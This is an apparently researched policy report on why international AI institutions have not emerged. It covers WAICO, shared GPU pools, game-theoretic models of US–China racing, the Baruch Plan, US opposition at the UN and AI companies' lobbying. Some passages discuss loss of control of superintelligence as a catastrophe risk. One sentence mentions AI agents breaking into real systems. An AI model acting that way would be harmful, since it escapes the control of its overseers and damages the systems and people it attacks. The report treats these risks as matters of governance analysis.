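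### Where the mapping paper placed WAICO

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed organization with fourteen other AI governance instruments and institutions. The researchers, at Tsinghua University and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, used public documents to code each one by who may join, how much formal structure it has, and what it emphasizes.

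To measure emphasis, they gave principles such as sovereignty and safety a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of them:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive result means a document leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative result means it leans towards rights and safety. Breadth of membership runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (open to every state). The formalization score counts how many of five things a body has: a budget, a secretariat, a published charter, voting rules, and a clear list of members. The table shows six of the fifteen cases.

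| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Emphasis on development (0–2) | Formalization (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| International network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
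| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues concluded that WAICO would be the first organization both open to every state, without a test of political values, and mainly concerned with development. Only China's own 2023 initiative, a declaration, already had both features. They saw in this combination a second pole of AI governance. They also found that none of the eight Western or like-minded bodies gave development a high priority, while six of the other seven did. This is good evidence that the established Western and like-minded bodies had left room for an organization like WAICO.

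The position looks less empty if it is defined more broadly, because UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all, has the same top score for development and leans the same way, though less strongly. The scores also compare a short founding statement with negotiated legal texts, and the researchers had not tested whether other coders would reach the same results. Above all, the coding measures what documents emphasize, so a body can get the top score for development before it has provided any chips or training.

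The signed agreement now gives WAICO a public charter, voting rules and a list of founding members, which would raise its formalization score from 1 to at least 3. A working secretariat and a budget would bring it to 5. Two of the researchers' expectations have also held up. Most signatories are developing countries, and Magliveras found no criteria for membership beyond the Council's approval. The researchers also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a mostly Western group that ties membership to democratic values. Of the 37 listed signatories, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had also joined the partnership.

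### Regional pools of chips

According to Xinhua, participants in the Bridgetown summit also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies together give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs.

Sharing a large computing cluster makes sense for small countries, which could not staff one or keep it busy on their own. A pool of 1,000 Nvidia H100s for the 15 full members of the Caribbean Community would cost roughly $50–85 million, at the industry's usual $30–50 billion per gigawatt. Each country's equal share would be about 67 chips running all year, enough to adapt open models and run them for public services. The whole pool would need more than a year and a half to repeat the training of GPT-4, so it would not help anyone reach the frontier.

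At the same prices, the UN's fund would pay for 60–100 megawatts of data centres if Guterres raised all $3 billion and spent none of it on skills, data or electricity. That is at most about a tenth of the Colossus 2 data centre, though it would still be a great deal of computing for countries that have almost none.

A pool is also easier to control than a collection of downloaded models, because its operators can see who is using the chips and stop a suspicious job. Members would have to agree on who gets priority, who pays for replacements after a few years, and which country hosts the machines, since the host could cut off its neighbours in a dispute.

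### Does WAICO already do the job?

| Condition | WAICO | UN global fund | Regional GPU pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Signed agreement, in force after three ratifications | Proposed; the Compact asked only for financing options | Proposed in Bridgetown |
| United States and China as members | China only | Not settled | Not settled |
| Powers or resources for the job | May run training, matching and joint projects; no known stock of computing power | Would make grants | Would share chips |
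| Budget and staff | Rules for contributions; no known budget | $3 billion target; pledges unclear | None known |
| Work begun | Preparations | Fundraising | No |

WAICO arguably fills part of this role. Its members have agreed in writing to widen access to AI, while supporters of the UN fund have not secured such an agreement. Distributing AI also requires much less authority than enforcing rules, because nobody has to admit inspectors or obey orders. One willing supplier can be enough to start, and China has capable open-weight models, companies looking for customers abroad and a political reason to be generous. US absence therefore matters less than it would for an enforcement agency. It matters most for computing power, because US export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy.

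Sceptics can reply that WAICO has not yet added anything. Blablová thinks it mostly looks like a grouping of work China already does with individual countries. China could offer the training places, for example, without an organization. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, so they will depend heavily on whoever supplies the technology and may end up adopting Chinese standards. Guey and colleagues thought the design best suited a body that coordinates the positions of developing countries, "a caucus with an address". A caucus could help its members get better terms from suppliers, but it would not supply anything itself.

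The sceptics are right so far. WAICO meets the condition on mandate, subject to ratification, and half of the condition on membership, but it does not yet meet the conditions on budget and work. It therefore only just qualifies as a partial version of the model, and falls much further short of the full version than China's description of it as a landmark suggests. It could progress fairly quickly if the Council adopted a budget and paid for computing time or courses that members could not already get directly from China.

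## Rivalry between the United States and China as an explanation

A common explanation for the missing bodies is competition between the United States and China, the two countries that lead in frontier AI. According to this explanation, each fears that common limits, or a duty to share, would help the other more, so neither accepts a common body. Evidence that the two compete is not enough to support this explanation, which also requires that the fear kept at least one of them out and that the body needed both.

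### When each side gains by racing

The table shows the decision as a game in which each country either accepts limits on frontier AI or races. Each cell lists the payoff for the United States first and China second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | China accepts limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States accepts limits | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

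If China accepts limits, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by accepting limits and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although both would get 4 by accepting limits. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't help because each country would gain by breaking its own. A common agency would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty that reduces the payoff for racing alone from 5 to below 4.

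*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the same result from a formula:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Here ψ is a positive number that measures how intense the rivalry is. A country that pauses alone lowers its own capability and leaves its rival's unchanged, so it always loses security. But the formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both countries. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a later one. A government that took the later danger more seriously would use a different formula.

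### When only trust is missing

Suppose that racing alone is worth 3 instead of 5, because it might start a war or end in a loss of control. Each country now prefers limits if the other accepts them, but would still rather race if the other races. Mutual limits and a mutual race are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed competition between states as both kinds of game.

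How much trust the countries need to accept limits depends on the payoffs. If the United States thinks there is a probability *p* that China will accept limits, accepting them is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Accepting limits is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, a probability above about 22% would be enough.

Katzke and Futerman argue for the trust version in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Supporters of a race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give the winner a decisive military advantage, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the prospect of such an advantage makes the race extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the data centres before the system was ready, nobody could stop such a powerful system if its developers lost control, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow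 their own government.

They also explain why a government that knows all this might race anyway. In their example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if the United States builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. They would hold back if they put the chance of China building it below 10%.

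Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether rival countries face a prisoner's dilemma or only a lack of trust depends on how bad their governments think a loss of control would be. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A simplified version of their calculation takes two equally capable countries competing for a prize worth 1, which goes entirely to the winner. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, worth 0.5. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the prize. If *C* is below about 2.3, a country does better by racing even when the other pauses, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. If *C* is higher, each country prefers to pause as long as it trusts the other to do the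 same.

An agreement that both countries want can also become unstable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, which gives the leader time to notice and restart. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months. In Gan's example, the burden of deterring a secret advance outweighs the agreement's benefits after about 19 months. The inputs are illustrative, but the problem would affect any pause that let the stock of chips grow.

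### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States proposed to the Soviet Union that an international body control atomic energy, then a new and dangerous technology. The two countries had agreed in December 1945 to set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet government insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters because the Soviet Union had a veto there, while most members of the General Assembly were closer to Washington.

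In March 1946, a US committee advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an Atomic Development Authority. The committee didn't think inspections would be enough, so it wanted the authority to own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

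Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman chose to lead the negotiations, made the plan tougher. On 14 June, he told the commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The final plan called for swift punishment of violators that no veto could block, and left more of the mining to private companies. It also called for an early survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end.

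*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this order of steps a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States could have learned where the Soviet mines and laboratories were and then abandoned the plan with little loss. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both first.

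Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and only then discuss how to check compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. This brought the Soviet Union closer to accepting inspection, but not to giving up the veto.

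*U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and opposed foreign inspections. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and thought it gave them diplomatic leverage. Disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran were destroying what trust remained, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Gromyko wrote forty years later that Stalin would not have given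 up a Soviet bomb and understood that Truman would not give up the American ones. If that is right, the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, and a fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the plan.

### What the plan can teach about AI

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, object to plans that lock in one country's lead, as they think the Baruch Plan did. This objection is less persuasive against a treaty that requires equal concessions from both countries at the same time.

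Zaidi and Dafoe warn against using the outcome as the main evidence, because it is a single case that one large shock might have changed. They also list many differences between AI and nuclear weapons besides the role of private companies and AI's civilian uses. For example, the accident risks of AI are harder to picture than a destroyed city. A country that can always retaliate gains little from more nuclear weapons, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. In 2021, before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, they thought cooperation would be easier in other respects than in 1946, because the great powers knew more about each other and their interests conflicted less.

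In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear framework altogether, arguing that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

Scholars also draw different but compatible conclusions about evenly matched rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe think that equal military power in 1946 would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Roussel and colleagues find that countries are most tempted to race when neither is far ahead, and Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Equal rivals may find it easier to agree on terms, but each has less time to respond if the other cheats.

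### The evidence since 2023

The clearest evidence of rivalry is in trade policy. In October 2022, before most of the proposals for new institutions, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to keep them from helping China's military. It tightened the rules a year later. Under these controls, a benefit-distribution organization could not send the most advanced American chips to China without the US government's permission.

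American policy has not consistently put staying ahead of China first. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for the US government receiving a quarter of the revenue.

China has responded with its own controls. In 2025 it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs, and the Associated Press reported that the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments in September 2026. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not accessing them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry said most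 AI technology would remain freely exportable. China can therefore restrict its most sensitive systems and still supply open models to other members of WAICO.

The two countries have also joined different institutions. The United States belongs to the network of national testing institutes, China belongs to WAICO, and neither belongs to both. Brookings titled a July 2026 briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Still, both countries signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and in 2024 each supported the other's General Assembly resolution on AI.

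China's official position is that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and opposed exclusive groups. The Center on International Cooperation wrote that when the Security Council discussed frontier AI in September 2026, the United States and China answered from opposite positions.

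This makes it hard to argue that China has refused every common body. But its preference for the UN also serves its interests, since many developing countries there share its views on sovereignty and access to technology. The United States had a similar advantage in 1946, when it could count on a majority in the General Assembly. China's initiative also stresses national sovereignty, and supporting talks about an institution does not mean it would let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Nobody has tested China's position by offering equal inspections in both countries.

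### What rivals have managed to agree

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on much more than the failure of the Baruch Plan would suggest.

| Year | Agreement | What it required of the two superpowers |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | IAEA founded | No limits on their own arsenals |
| 1963 | Washington–Moscow hotline | Keeping a line open |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not helping others get the bomb; negotiating on disarmament |
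| 1972 | First Moscow arms agreements | Limits on missiles and missile defences |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Destroying a class of missiles, with inspections |

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, so rivalry alone does not prevent shared institutions or even intrusive inspections.

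The earliest agreements required little of the superpowers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained other countries. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the "tacit partnership" behind it, which formed when the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. The superpowers accepted limits on their own weapons only after each could destroy the other.

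The US–China incident channel of September 2026 resembles the Cold War hotline. It requires warnings but limits neither country's AI. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the wider dialogue was meant to protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Cold War record and the channel therefore support a narrower version of the explanation, in which rivals can cooperate when both gain and neither falls behind, but resist limits on their own strength until they see the race as dangerous or impossible to win.

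### Which of the four models rivalry can explain

If rivalry were the main cause in every case, the bodies that don't need both countries should have been much easier to create. The table compares the four bodies by whether they need both countries.

| Institutional model | Does it need both countries? | What rivalry explains |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement agency | Yes, to cover most frontier developers | Much of its absence |
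| Emergency-response body | Yes, for full coverage | Reluctance to share sensitive details |
| Joint frontier project | No | The absence of a joint US–Chinese project |
| Benefit-distribution organization | No, one large supplier could start it | Limits on chips and separate memberships |

Rivalry is most convincing as an explanation for the absence of an enforcement agency, which would limit the two countries' own strength. It explains much less about the absence of an emergency body, since a warning helps the country that receives it and does little harm to the sender if it leaves out technical secrets. It also does not explain why other governments have not created such a body among themselves and invited the two powers to join later. Rivalry can even encourage benefit distribution, because each power has a reason to offer other countries technology to gain their support. China's launch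 of WAICO fits that pattern, although WAICO has not yet distributed anything.

Allies could also build institutions without the other side. Cold War rivalry helped produce NATO and CoCom, a committee that coordinated US and allied export controls against the Soviet bloc. O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also reviews, would create a similar club for AI. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

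China could still influence such a club from outside. If the allies slowed their own developers, Chinese developers could catch up, and fear of this might discourage the allies from licensing AI even among themselves. In Gan's example, a six-month lead would give the allies about a year before the follower caught up, enough for short safety reviews but not for an indefinite pause.

That objection does not apply to a joint frontier project, in which allies would pool their money and chips to build AI faster. Competition with China is a reason to start such a project, and the allies would not need China's consent. Belfield's version, however, would require the United States to share its lead with its allies.

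## Opposition from the United States as an explanation

The US government has resisted new international AI bodies under two presidents, for reasons that go beyond its competition with China. If this resistance is the main reason the four bodies do not exist, efforts to create them should have made progress when the United States was more cooperative, and other states should have struggled to build anything without it.

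Most leading AI developers are American, and American companies design most of the advanced chips. An enforcement agency that the United States did not join could not inspect those developers on US soil or rely on US export law to punish a country that broke the rules. It would also lose money and expertise, because the United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget, more than any other member, and many of the engineers who know how to train and test frontier models work for American companies.

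A government can weaken an international body by staying out of it, by joining the negotiations and bargaining down its mandate, or by discouraging allies from going further, and the United States has done some of each.

### Cooperation without new agencies, 2023–2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, which it then tried to extend abroad. The commitments contributed to the G7's code of conduct that October, which a group of 53 countries had endorsed by May 2024, according to Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly*.

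They were also the basis for a UN resolution on safe AI that the United States drafted. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 21 March 2024, with support from Russia and China. Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) reported that American officials had negotiated for months and left military uses out of the text.

Five weeks later, Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, described a confidential paper that the United States had sent to other governments. In it, the United States called any new UN "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature and argued that existing agencies could do the work. For example, the Food and Agriculture Organization could study AI's uses in food security, and the World Meteorological Organization its uses in weather forecasting. The United States also argued that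 a scientific panel might fail to agree on technical questions and that a new policy forum might duplicate older ones on internet governance. It warned governments not to read the March resolution as a call for new agencies.

There were also obstacles within the UN. UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, which both had AI programmes, argued that they already did what the UN's technology envoy was proposing. The High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose ideas the American paper criticized, had itself conceded that it was too early for an agency modelled on the IAEA.

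In March 2024 the advisory body wanted $10 billion to start the global fund. A draft of the Global Digital Compact dated 1 April proposed $100 million, and the final text in September included only a request for financing options. It is unclear who was responsible for the cut to $100 million, but the final wording was close to what the United States wanted.

Some American officials also doubted that strict controls could work. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Nathaniel Fick, the head of the State Department's cyberspace bureau, told senators in November 2023 that controlling access to software and AI was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". Fick thought the United States should concentrate on "running faster".

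The Biden administration was more willing to support looser arrangements. In November 2024, it hosted the first meeting of the network of national AI testing institutes in San Francisco. A month later, it convened the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Britain had convened the first in July 2023.

### Open rejection from 2025

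At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, which China signed. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) cited Vance's remarks as a sign that the Trump administration might move away from multilateral governance.

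The change took a year to show up in a UN vote on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus. The United States could have demanded a vote. It did so at the same meeting on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

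Four weeks later the American representative told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, replied that people had misread US scepticism and that the United States could still lead within an inclusive process.

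Gill was too optimistic. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's 40 members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links to Russian state institutions. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Inquirer.

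| Date | General Assembly decision | Result | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution on safe AI, drafted by the United States | Consensus | Sponsor |
| July 2024 | Resolution on AI skills and capacity, drafted by China | Consensus | In favour |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Adopted without a vote | Accepted it |
| August 2025 | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue created | Consensus | Did not ask for a vote |
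| February 2026 | Panel members appointed | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Against |

President Trump was also withdrawing the United States from other international bodies. In January 2026, the United States left the World Health Organization, and Trump ordered withdrawals from 66 other organizations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The US withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect at the end of December. Although none of these is mainly an AI body, the climate panel was the usual model for a scientific panel on AI, the WHO is one of the best precedents for an emergency body, and UNESCO wrote the first widely adopted international standard on AI ethics. The United States has stayed in the IAEA and in the network of testing institutes.

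Eight days after losing the vote on the panel, the administration presented its alternative at the AI summit in New Delhi. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said again that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He offered countries a Tech Corps of American volunteers to help them use AI in public services, along with financing through the World Bank and two US agencies. The United States also signed an AI partnership with India, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

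In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity in Washington. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he called the American approach "innovation sovereignty", meaning that a country should aim to contribute to new technology rather than try to make every part of it at home.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

In a speech in the UN General Assembly's debate on 22 September, Trump promised to encourage AI and dismissed international control of it as a "globalist scheme", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the debate that month, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to a UN count cited by the Center on International Cooperation.

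The Security Council met the next day. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted common standards for testing frontier models, and Amodei also proposed ways for states to verify what the models can do, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported.

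The heads of two leading American AI companies asked for more international cooperation than their own government would accept. Kratsios replied that fears about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits.

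China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. He called for an early global framework with broad support and for better cross-border emergency response, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the speech. He also criticized countries that form exclusive technology groups and make others choose sides, and he praised WAICO. China repeated the call for UN leadership at another Council debate on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

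The two positions are closer on enforcement. Fu did not propose an agency that could inspect Chinese laboratories, and said each country had the right to choose its own AI technology. Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should set controls at the national level, Xinhua reported. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a binding measure in the Council, so even a friendlier American government could not have guaranteed that one would pass.

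### The American arguments

American officials have made several arguments against these bodies, and the arguments work better against some of the four than others.

At the February vote, the US representative objected on grounds of sovereignty. She called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She argued that the UN should not try to regulate AI because it would decide economic and strategic competition. Sovereignty would be a serious objection to an agency that sent foreign inspectors into American data centres, but the panel's reports are not allowed to prescribe policy, so the objection to it is weak.

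US officials also argue that rules would slow innovation. In September 2025 the United States said that broad overregulation encourages centralization and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. This is a fair criticism of a consortium like MAGIC, which would have a monopoly on the most advanced AI, but it hardly applies to an emergency body that only receives and passes on warnings.

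There is more evidence for the fear that rivals will capture an international body. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Others had similar worries before Trump returned to office. In 2024, Lynch reported, a coalition of civil society groups warned that authoritarian states were using the talks on the Global Digital Compact to promote state control of the internet. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes how China worked with the G77, a bloc of developing countries, to promote strict sovereignty and non-interference in the same talks. Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, argues in *UN Attempts AI Power Grab* that digital policy should stay in open forums where companies and experts take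 part alongside governments.

The United States has reason to worry about being outvoted in the General Assembly, where every country has one vote and only one other country sided with it in February. But boycotting a body leaves its rules to the countries that join. An agency's founding treaty could also protect large members, for example by giving them permanent seats on its board.

The Trump administration prefers to test models domestically. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking companies to let the government review models before release for cybersecurity and national security risks. The United States can cover most frontier developers this way without waiting for a treaty. But participation is voluntary, and other governments have to trust the US government's account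 of the results.

Abroad, the administration favours deals with individual countries and small groups. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that a July 2025 order on AI exports aimed to have other countries adopt American technology, standards and governance models. The United States therefore wants some common rules, provided that it writes them. This approach suits the country that leads in AI, but it gives others little say in rules they would have to follow.

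This opposition rested on doubt about the danger itself. In a September 2025 speech to the Security Council, the United States listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among "ideological fixations". A year later, after AI agents had broken into real systems, Kratsios argued mainly that worries about control did not justify a pause.

### A softer tone in October and November

On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a national task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg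 reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

These remarks show more concern about AI's risks but do not withdraw the objection to international bodies. Helberg had already said in June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing with other countries how to coordinate on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September fits this narrower approach.

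### Did the four bodies do better under Biden?

The four predicted institutions hardly advanced. No government began negotiating an enforcement agency or a joint frontier project with the United States, and the proposed UN fund lost its starting capital before it was created. The Geneva talks with China in May 2024 did not produce a system for reporting incidents. The clearest gains were the network of testing institutes and a UN commitment to create a panel and a dialogue, but none of these does the work intended for any of the four institutions.

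The change of president therefore cannot explain why the bodies are missing. The Biden administration also opposed new UN bodies, though it was politer and more willing to sign declarations. Comparing the two administrations shows only the difference between reluctance and open hostility, which was small for these four bodies. It does not show how much American opposition matters, because Washington has not actively supported any of them.

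The US–China channel, the closest approximation to the emergency model, unexpectedly came from the Trump administration, which rejects global governance more vocally than any other. Trump probably found the channel easier to accept because it does not restrict what American developers build and has no secretariat that other countries could control.

### What states have built without Washington

The UN panel still started work after the United States voted against its members. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that the panel released a preliminary report at the Global Dialogue's first meeting, where Guterres also announced the Global Fund for AI. The European Union enforces its AI Act against American companies, although Helberg has warned that EU rules are driving them away. China and its partners founded WAICO,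 and seven European countries are setting up a joint laboratory.

An older example is the International Criminal Court. The United States voted against its founding treaty in 1998 and never joined, but the court opened in 2002 and now has about 120 members. Much as the European Commission can regulate American models on the European market, the court can try Americans for crimes committed on a member's territory, but it has no police to arrest them. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on its prosecutor and several judges. A group of states can create a body against American wishes, but its reach will probably be limited and it may face retaliation.

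American opposition is therefore a strong explanation for the lack of an enforcement agency that covers most frontier developers. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of a benefit-distribution organization. European, Gulf or Asian governments could pay the $3 billion the UN wants for its fund between them. They would still need American export licences for some advanced chips, but not for training courses or open-weight models. American opposition is an even weaker explanation for the lack of a European frontier project, whose founders need more money and chips than they have committed so far.

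American opposition also does not fully explain why the 20 countries behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models have not set up a shared incident desk for emergencies. They would need only a few dozen staff and a telephone number, and the United States could not stop them. Instead, they have asked UN members to explore creating an institution. They may believe that a desk would be useless without reports from American companies, in which case the United States is holding them back simply by staying out. But victims can report break-ins too, and Australia, Kenya or Barbados would not need American permission to warn one another.

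## What AI companies wanted

A shared incident desk would depend on AI companies for most of the information it passed on. Companies also own the models an inspector would test and employ many of the people able to test them, so their preferences could partly explain why the predicted institutions did not appear. Critics often accuse them of endorsing international oversight in general, then resisting or softening the specific rules that would bind them. This fits much of what companies did before 2026, but it fits less well since the summer of 2026, when several of the largest developers asked for stricter rules and others in the industry openly disagreed.

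### Endorsements and objections, 2022–2025

In May 2023 OpenAI's founders called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That month, TIME reported, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not mention any institution or any duty for companies. Altman also said in May that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days. In 2022 OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves.

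A California bill, SB 1047, divided the companies in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

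A year later Greg Brockman, one of the three founders who had proposed the international agency, backed a political fund called Leading the Future. The fund started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules.

In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory "even as they oppose any specific proposals in practice". "Any" is too strong, given what Anthropic and Musk did in California. The evidence also comes almost entirely from national, state and EU law. No government has shown the companies a draft treaty for an AI agency, so nobody knows how strongly they would oppose one.

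### How companies can influence the rules

Chesterman's claim rests partly on a study by Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), *AI Regulation in the European Union*, which analysed responses to the EU's public consultations on AI. Every type of respondent, including business, supported some regulation. Businesses worried less about AI's harms than other respondents did and wanted laxer rules, and the difference was larger in countries with stronger AI industries. The study did not measure whether businesses got the rules they asked for.

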